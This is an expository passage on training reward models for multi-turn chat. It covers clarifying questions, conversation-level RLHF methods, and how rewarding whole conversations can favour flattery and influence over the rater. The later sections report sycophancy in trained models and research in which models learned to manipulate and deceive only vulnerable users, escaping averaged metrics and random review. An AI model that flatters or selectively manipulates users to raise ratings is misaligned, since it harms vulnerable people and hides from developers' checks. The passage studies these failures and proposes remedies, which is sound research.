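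The models made some use of the past choices, since including them raised accuracy on one training dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Their alternative takes the past choices out of the text and uses them to adjust some of the model's weights towards the responses the user chose and away from those she rejected. It was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods.

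### Comparing scores across conversations

A reward model trained on choices between two responses can't learn how satisfied users are in one conversation compared with another, even if it uses the full history, because g(*h*) cancels within each pair. This matters when developers use reward scores to select the best responses from a large pool as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect with HelpSteer, a dataset with four rated responses to each question. They trained some small reward models to match the full ratings, including each question's average, and others to match only the differences between responses to the same question. They then selected the 30% of responses to new questions that each model scored highest.

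With the larger of two base models, the reward models that learned the averages selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by the models that learned only the differences. But the models that learned only the differences were slightly better at ranking two responses to the same question (76.1% against 75.3%). A developer who tests reward models only on such pairs would therefore pick the one that is worse at selecting responses.

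In a live conversation, however, the average includes the user's mood. A reward model that learned this average would give low scores to everything said to a frustrated user, and a developer who kept only the highest-scoring responses would throw away good ones because they followed bad ones. HelpSteer's raters were annotators, not the people who had asked the questions, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results don't show how large this effect would be.

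### Longer histories and changing preferences

Tests of reward models have mostly used single questions, but some recent ones cover several turns. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) built a multi-turn test from 80 sets of prompts and found it harder for reward models than the companion test of helpfulness. Averaging several reward models, a common way to make scores more reliable, didn't help.

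Li, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the training data. They took the beginnings of existing conversations and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue each one twice, playing both user and assistant. For one continuation, they altered the instructions, which made every assistant reply worse. They added 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the combined set. They used it to pick the best of several candidate responses at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those guided by a reward model without the extra data. But no people judged the conversations, and Gemini had also written the extra data, so the new reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences.

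The missing context may also be in an earlier conversation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants classical methods in papers with one colleague and computational methods in papers with another. The benchmark has 756 such cases, in each of which a model has to infer what the user wants from eight earlier sessions and a new request. At least one earlier session always shares the new request's circumstances, but in some cases other sessions show the opposite preference.

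Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 did poorly at inferring users' preferences in CUPID. None exceeded 50% precision (the share of what it inferred that matched the user's preference) or 65% recall (the share of that preference it recovered). Models that inferred preferences better also wrote responses that satisfied them better, with a correlation of 0.764. CUPID tests chat models, not reward models, but it isolates finding the context, the step that Pitis and colleagues found hard. Language models simulated the users, though people checked that the sessions contained the evidence needed.

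*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) extended the problem to six months of simulated conversation, about 163,000 tokens per user. The paper explicitly presents the task as a test of reward models. The model must choose which of five responses best fits the user now. Sometimes a life event has changed the user's preference, and one of the wrong options fits the old preference. The best of 25 models got 52.8% right. All 25 chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

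Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models answered wrongly without the history. Any model that falls back on similar defaults will usually be wrong too. The user also mentions the life event without stating her new preference. She may become a chief executive and stop enjoying Socratic discussion, but many chief executives still enjoy it. Unless a later conversation shows the change, it is hidden context, and the correct answer is known only because the generator chose it. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Giving them only the relevant conversations instead of the full history did not raise it.

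The same paper also reports data from 160 real people, who rated their preferences over 13 weeks, before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in two to five of six related preferences. It is therefore often reasonable to assume that an old preference still holds, and a reward model that dropped preferences after every life event would make different mistakes. A chatbot could also ask the user whether a preference has changed.

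### Which effects of context to learn

A long conversation history also gives a reward model many more irrelevant details to overfit to. Reward models already overfit to features of single responses. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives the example of length, which models learn to reward because detailed answers tend to be both better and longer. The shortcuts that Wang and colleagues suspected would be an example of overfitting to the history.

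Long histories can also make a model worse at its task. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered questions over 100 turns. Their accuracy was roughly 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but only around 0.1 after turn 20. In conversations whose questions stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 when a verified summary replaced it. These models were answering questions, not scoring responses, so a reward model may behave differently, but the result gives reason to doubt that adding text can only help.

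The successful summaries were verified, and an unverified one might leave out the warfarin, so these results don't show that developers should cut the history. Developers should instead test both whether a reward model responds to relevant facts and whether it disregards irrelevant ones. *PairPref* (2026) has a suitable design for chat models. It pairs a situation where a remembered preference applies with one where it doesn't. The score is how often the model uses the preference in the first situation minus how often it uses it in the second, so a model that always or never uses the preference scores zero.

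A reward model shouldn't learn all the ways a conversation affects ratings. For example, a user's frustration and false beliefs affect how they rate responses, and a reward model that predicts those ratings perfectly will train a language model to give in to both.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *WildReward* when they trained a reward model on the conversation history, the latest message and the response. They took each rating from what the user wrote next. In a sample of 10,000 of these follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the complaints came from users whose requests the model had rightly refused. The researchers used another language model to find these cases, and it corrected about 572 labels in a final dataset of roughly 186,000.

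That small correction had a large effect. On test pairs where refusing was right, the reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrected labels and 28.5% without them. Peng and colleagues treat this as a clear gain, but on harmless requests the corrected model preferred the helpful answer to the refusal in only 72.0% of pairs, down from 97.0%. The uncorrected model had learned to score refusals low because they annoyed users, which helped on harmless requests but hurt on dangerous ones.

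A developer could test for such effects by rewriting stored histories in two ways. One version would keep every fact but make the user sound angry, and the other would keep her tone but add or remove a fact, such as the warfarin. If the anger alone changes the gap between two responses' scores, the reward model has probably learned something it shouldn't. The result is harder to interpret when the anger also shows what the user wants, as in a complaint about overlong answers.

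## Rewarding single turns, whole conversations and influence over the rater

A reward model that picks out the relevant facts from the whole history can still favour the wrong response, because a response also affects what happens next. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a speech for a colleague's retirement party. The chatbot could guess that she wants something funny and write it straight away, or it could ask whether the speech should be funny or formal and what the colleague is known for.

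She gives the question 50 out of 100, since she asked for a speech and didn't get one, but her reply to it leads to a speech that she rates 90. She gives the guess 70. There is a 0.7 probability that the guess suits her, and then after some editing she has a speech she rates 75. Otherwise she has to explain what was wrong, and she gives the final version 40. The final speech after a guess therefore gets an average rating of 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 40 = 64.5. The guess gets 20 points more than the question if training rewards each response with its own rating, but 25.5 points less on average if training uses the rating of the final speech.

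Adding the ratings of both turns also narrowly favours the question, by 140 to 134.5. If she had rated the question 40 instead of 50, the guess would have had the higher total, even though the question would still have led to the better speech.

Guessing is sometimes better than asking. If an extra turn is as bad for her as losing 20 points, asking is worth 70 points, so guessing is better when the guess has more than an 86% chance of suiting her.

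In reinforcement learning, Q(*h*, *y*) is the average reward of the whole conversation if the model gives response *y* after history *h* and then continues as usual. Without a deduction for the extra turn, Q is 90 for the question and 64.5 for the guess. Q depends on the model as well as the response, since a question is useless if the model doesn't use the reply.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

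People who label training data usually see the conversation so far and two candidate responses, but not how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models rarely ask for clarification. Their example is a query about football, a word that means different sports to different people. Labellers may prefer a complete answer about one sport to a clarifying question, which doesn't seem to answer anything.

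They instead label a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. Several simulated users, each expecting a different answer, reply to the question, and the model answers each of them. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. They score a direct answer by the share of users it satisfies and prefer it in a tie, which discourages needless questions.

The test used 1,960 factual queries and three small models. The table shows F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the answers matched what users expected. The models in the middle column learned which questions to ask from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

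| Base model | Always answers directly | Always asks, single-turn labels | Always asks, labels from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma, 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the final answer produced better questions in all three cases, by 4 to 6 points. The gain from asking a question rather than not asking is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 played the user and saw the expected answer before replying. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. For Llama 3, the gain was 12.5 points on ambiguous queries and 11.7 on unambiguous ones, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that questions help even with clear queries, but hints might explain some of the gain.

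Learning when to ask a clarifying question was harder than learning which question to ask. A Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choice. It was better at predicting when its own direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%).

### Preferences between whole conversations

A developer can also have raters compare two complete conversations. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that raters can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user responds and what the model does with the reply. Raters who compare complete conversations can take both into account.

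Their objective is a model whose conversations raters prefer to those of any rival at least half the time:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption that every conversation has a single score. Raters might prefer conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. The training algorithm, MTPO, has the model compete with itself. Each round sets

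new π(*y* | *h*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *h*)^(αη) × π(*y* | *h*)^(1−αη) × e^(ηQ(*h*, *y*))

where π₀ is the fixed reference copy, α sets how strongly it pulls the model back, and η is the size of the step. Q is now the chance that the finished conversation beats one from the current model, less a penalty for moving away from π₀. Suppose asking leads to a win 60% of the time and guessing 40%. With η at 5 and no pull from the reference copy, one round makes asking e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7 times, more probable relative to guessing.

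In the test, one language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with its own way of learning, such as class discussion. The teacher didn't know in advance how the student learned. Gemini Ultra supplied the preference labels for training and judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison. For the single-turn baseline, a judge compared two responses at one turn and tried to predict their effect on the whole conversation.

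With a 770-million-parameter teacher, ordinary RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single turns only 54.8% of the time. A variant of MTPO beat the single-turn version 72.3% of the time, so most of the gain came with the new algorithm. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, switching to whole conversations made a large difference by itself, and RLHF trained on them won 82% of comparisons.

Another baseline continued the conversation to its end from each response before judging them, but still compared responses turn by turn. It did no better than the baseline that relied on prediction. Lang and colleagues suggest that such estimates go out of date as training changes how the model would continue, so looking ahead has to be repeated with the current model. They also acknowledge that they aimed to match Gemini's preferences, and no person took part as student or judge.

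### Which turn deserves the credit

Rating a whole conversation creates a *credit assignment* problem, because the rating doesn't show which response led to it. If the model asks a good question and then writes a bad speech, a low final rating will count against the question too.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses it by branching conversations. Its method, REFUEL, has the current model talk to a simulated user up to a random turn, then samples two responses, *y* and *y*′, to the same history. The model continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores each whole conversation. Both share everything before the branch, so the difference between their scores, R − R′, equals Q(*h*, *y*) − Q(*h*, *y*′) on average.

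In the speech example, the question leads to 90 and a lucky guess to 75, a difference of 15. An unlucky guess makes the difference 50. The average is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 50 = 25.5, exactly the question's lead in Q. A single pair can be misleading, but many pairs give the right answer without anyone rating the question itself. Training then minimises

[(1/η)(log(π(*y* | *h*)/πₜ(*y* | *h*)) − log(π(*y*′ | *h*)/πₜ(*y*′ | *h*))) − (R − R′)]²

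where πₜ is the model before the update. The loss is zero when the model has shifted probability towards *y* in proportion to its lead.

REFUEL also has the model generate the histories it trains on. Developers often train on stored conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier responses, but in use, a model has to continue from its own responses, including its mistakes. The table separates the effect of the histories from the effect of looking ahead. All four versions use the same kind of update. The figures are the percentages of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each version's responses to those of the untrained Llama 3 8B model.

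| Histories used in training | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Stored conversations | Any turn, played out to the end | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The model's own | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| The model's own (REFUEL) | Any turn, played out to the end | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change adds two or three points to the average, and together they add five. The version with the best first responses is the worst of the four by turn 5. The differences between neighbouring rows are small given that a win rate from 500 test prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points at any one turn.

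Gao and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 3.1 70B in long dialogues, though only at turns 4 and 5 and by 3 to 4 points. The larger model had the higher average (61.2%). The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several simpler methods that other researchers have adapted to conversations, including DMPO, a version of direct preference optimisation for tasks in which a model acts over many turns.

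### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate the value of a response by simulating the next few turns several times and averaging the rewards:

value of *y* after *h* = average of R(*h*, *y*, simulated continuation | *g*)

Here *g* is the user's goal, which the simulated user is given and the model has to discover. The reward R adds a score for how well the result meets that goal to a language-model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation is, then subtracts a penalty for the text the user has to write and read. The penalty keeps a model from raising its score indefinitely by asking more questions.

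In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Response A supplies complete code, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Response B asks about such details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A. When the simulation covers two or three further turns, B scores much higher because the final code works.

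They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on document writing, coding and mathematics, and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The best overall version raised the share of code that passed its tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, and mathematical accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5%. The reported 18.5% average improvement in task performance is a relative gain over low starting scores. Interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but the training reward also included a language model's rating of interactivity.

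The study also included 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three models over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original one, and people spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of people using the trained model gave their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. If the three groups were equal in size, that difference is barely statistically significant at the 5% level. People also rated the interaction every three turns. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings fell for the original model and rose for the trained one.

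These are ratings by participants, so they are better evidence that people benefit from conversation-level training than the results with simulated students and users. Unlike a simulated user, who always replies, a real one may lose patience. On another set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases and 28% of clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model. It was better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also asked nearly three times as many unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information she had already given it.

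### Turn-by-turn and whole-dialogue ratings by people

Conversation-level training needs ratings of whole conversations, which don't always show what ratings of single turns show. Smith and colleagues compared the two using versions of BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Facebook. In each comparison, they expected the full BlenderBot to be better than a version with shorter responses, fewer parameters or no training on dialogue. The table shows how often raters preferred the full version. For the single-model ratings, the researchers calculated how often the full version's ratings would be higher than the other version's.

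| What the other version lacked | Pairs, each turn | Pairs, whole dialogue | One model, each turn | One model, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Ratings of whole dialogues were slightly more sensitive to length and model size. Choices at each turn were much more sensitive to dialogue training, perhaps because people easily notice when a reply to the message they just wrote makes no sense.

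However, the raters' roles also differed. Participants chose between responses at each turn, while observers compared pairs of finished dialogues. The gap is also smaller than the 93% suggests, because that figure is the share of conversations in which the full version won more turns. The full version won 82% of individual turns after the first, still above 70%. In the single-model columns, where the same participant rated both the turns and the dialogue, the two methods differed by at most 7 points.

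First impressions could be misleading even in these short conversations. The full version did very badly against the smaller one on the first turn, apparently because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often, but it did better later.

Participants' ratings of later turns predicted their final score better than their ratings of earlier turns did. A developer who trains on the final score may therefore reward a pleasant ending more than a useful question at the start. Branching, as in REFUEL, shows which response caused a higher score, but it can't correct a score that gives the ending too much weight.

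### When a response changes the rater

The clarifying question earns its reward because it leads to a better speech, but a response can also raise later ratings by influencing the rater. Suppose a user asks for comments on her business plan. If the response is careful criticism, she gives it 65 and gives each of the next three responses 65 as well. If the response is flattery, she gives it 60 because she had hoped for more detail, but it puts her in a good mood, and she gives each of the next three responses 75 even though they are no more useful. Rewarding single turns favours the criticism, while rewarding the whole conversation favours the flattery, with a total of 285 against 260.

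As with the clarifying question, the response loses a few points now but leads to more points later. A training method that uses only ratings can't distinguish better later responses from a rater who has become more generous.

The earlier split of a score into q(*h*, *y*) and g(*h*) explains why conversation-level training is more likely to reward influence over the rater. When a rater chooses between two responses to the same history, g(*h*) cancels, so a model gains nothing by putting users in a generous mood. But two conversations that branch at the first turn have different histories from the second turn on, so g(*h*) no longer cancels. The flattered user's extra 10 points on each later response are a change in g(*h*), and they count in full. Conversation-level training therefore rewards the model for causing a level shift, as well as properly crediting it for asking a clarifying question.

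Some of the benefit of conversation-level training doesn't depend on the user's reactions. In another test by Gao and colleagues, the user's messages came from stored conversations and stayed the same whatever the model said. On Anthropic's dialogue data, REFUEL still had a win rate of 82.8% against a baseline, compared with 80.2% for the best last-turn method. That gain can only come from the model handling its own earlier responses better.

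A model can also be trained solely to influence the person it talks to. Lang and colleagues trained a simulated car dealer to sell at the highest price. The dealer that learned from preferences between conversations earned an average reward of 57.1, close to the 58.4 of one trained directly on the price. They point out that asking too much at first can look like a mistake but be part of a good sales strategy, which benefits the dealer but makes the customer pay more. Training a chatbot on its user's ratings similarly rewards whatever makes her rate generously, whether or not it helps her.

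### Whose standard should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. The usual mathematical model of a series of decisions has one fixed reward function. The paper replaces that function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently values. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same event can score differently before and after the change. A developer then has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

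Two cases with invented scores illustrate the difficulty. In the first, the user with the business plan receives either careful comments or flattery. In the second, the woman who takes warfarin receives either the ibuprofen dose alone or the dose with a warning from which she learns that the two drugs interact.

| Conversation | Score by her initial standard | Score by her standard at the end |
|---|---|---|
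| Careful comments | 65 | 65 |
| Flattery | 45 | 80 |
| Dose only | 80 | 80 |
| Dose and warning | 65 | 90 |

If training uses her standard at the end of the conversation, it favours both the warning and the flattery. Using her initial standard would rule out the flattery, but also the warning, because she hadn't known that she needed it. A stricter rule would let the model change her standard only if the change is acceptable by both her old and new standards. That would block flattery, but it would also stop the model from teaching her anything she didn't already want to know.

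The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and concludes that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. It also argues that existing training methods may systematically encourage questionable influence when preferences can change.

This is an argument about incentives, so it doesn't establish how often models learn to influence people. It also doesn't show that all changes in a rater's standard are equally suspect. The warning changed the woman's mind by telling her something true and relevant, which she could check with a pharmacist. Developers can't tell from the scores alone whether a standard changed in this way, so they need other evidence of how it changed.

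### Flattery within a single response

People may like a flattering response as soon as they read it, so a model can benefit from flattery without changing anyone over time. PRISM-X, in which people compared models with and without training on PRISM ratings, provides the clearest measurement. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' responses from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, which included excessive agreement and unwarranted praise. They also scored 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences, and 0.46 higher for specificity.

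They also estimated how each trait related to people's ratings from 0 to 100, holding response length and the other traits constant. One extra point of specificity was associated with 4.88 more rating points, one of sycophancy with 2.25, and one of relationship-seeking with 1.11. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait gives a rough idea of the traits' importance: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The two trained models scored 4.3 and 5.8 points above the unmodified one, so sycophancy could account for perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their lead. However, sycophancy wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the higher ratings, and GPT-5.4 may count warmth that suits the conversation as sycophancy.

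The trained models learned from pairs of responses to the same history, so any general rise in a user's generosity applied to both responses and cancelled out. Their sycophancy is therefore evidence of a bias that appears in a single response, and training on single turns was enough to produce it. People's ratings don't always favour agreement. In the document-writing study by Wu and colleagues, one participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

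OpenAI trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up usually applies to one response, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to make users rate more generously over time. The simplest explanation is that users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable responses and training made such responses more common, though OpenAI's other changes may also have contributed.

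The episode also shows a weakness in testing before release. OpenAI's small trials relied on the same kind of user feedback, so a model that has learned to please the users who rate it should do well in them.

### Finding the users who respond

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested the effect of optimizing much harder for user feedback. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in several realistic uses. The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

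A model can raise its average rating by manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose honest responses get 60 from everyone, while manipulative ones get 95 from the 2% of users who are vulnerable and 30 from the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the average to 31.3, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 60.7. A developer who watches the average would see a gain of less than one point, even though ratings from vulnerable users rose by 35 points. The conversation history often contains clues to which users are vulnerable.

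Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Testers who pose as users would see nothing wrong unless they happened to show the signs of vulnerability that the model had learned.

This experiment is stronger evidence of learned manipulation than the GPT-4o episode because the researchers controlled the training. The result doesn't require long-run influence, though, since the model can find people who already reward the tactic. The users were also simulated, so the experiment shows what training can produce when such users exist, but not how many real users would respond the same way.

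### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward only the current turn. This removes the incentive to accept a lower rating now in order to make the rater more generous later. But it also brings back the preference for guessing over asking, and the PRISM-X models became more sycophantic when trained this way. A compromise is to reward the effects of a response over the next few turns. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two further turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation. Two turns are enough to reward a clarifying question, but flattery can also raise ratings within that time.

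Where possible, a developer can reward the conversation by a result that the user's mood can't affect, such as whether the final code passes its tests. A clarifying question then still gets credit if it leads to working code, while flattery gets none. Retirement speeches and marriage advice have no such test, and the user's mood and trust matter most in these conversations.

Observers could rate the conversation in place of the user. Their standards should shift less because they weren't the ones being praised, though they can still find a flattering conversation pleasant to read. Flattery doesn't shift a fixed reward model's standards, but the problem remains if the model was trained on participants' ratings. Given enough conversation-level ratings, it will learn that users rate generously after flattery, and it will reward flattery as a result.

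*RLHS* (2025) proposes using a language model to simulate the outcome of following the advice and showing raters that outcome before they judge. This gives raters some of the evidence that users otherwise get only days later. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training with this kind of hindsight served users better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

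Rare harms are another difficulty. Suppose a dangerous answer harms one user in 50, and raters give it 85 when the simulated outcome is harmless and 0 otherwise. Its average is 83.3, so it beats a safe but less convenient answer that always gets 80. To prevent this, raters would need to see the risk itself or several outcomes side by side, and the simulator would have to model the danger.

Williams and Carroll consider continued safety training and the use of language-model judges to filter out harmful responses during training. A filter can remove manipulation that the judge detects, but undetected manipulation still earns the higher reward, so training favours it. The judge also has to examine conversations with vulnerable users separately, because an average over all users hides them.

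A developer could also measure the change in the rater directly. After their conversations, users would rate a few standard responses unrelated to what they had discussed. If the flattered user now gives these 10 points more than comparable users do, the developer could subtract 10 points from her other ratings before training. This corrects for a general rise in generosity. To correct for a new taste for flattery as well, the developer would need to include some standard responses that are flattering and some that aren't.

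The same measurement would help settle whether conversation-level training causes such changes at all. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a model trained on single turns or one trained on whole conversations, then have everyone rate the same standard responses. A difference between the groups would show that one model changed its raters more than the other. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points.
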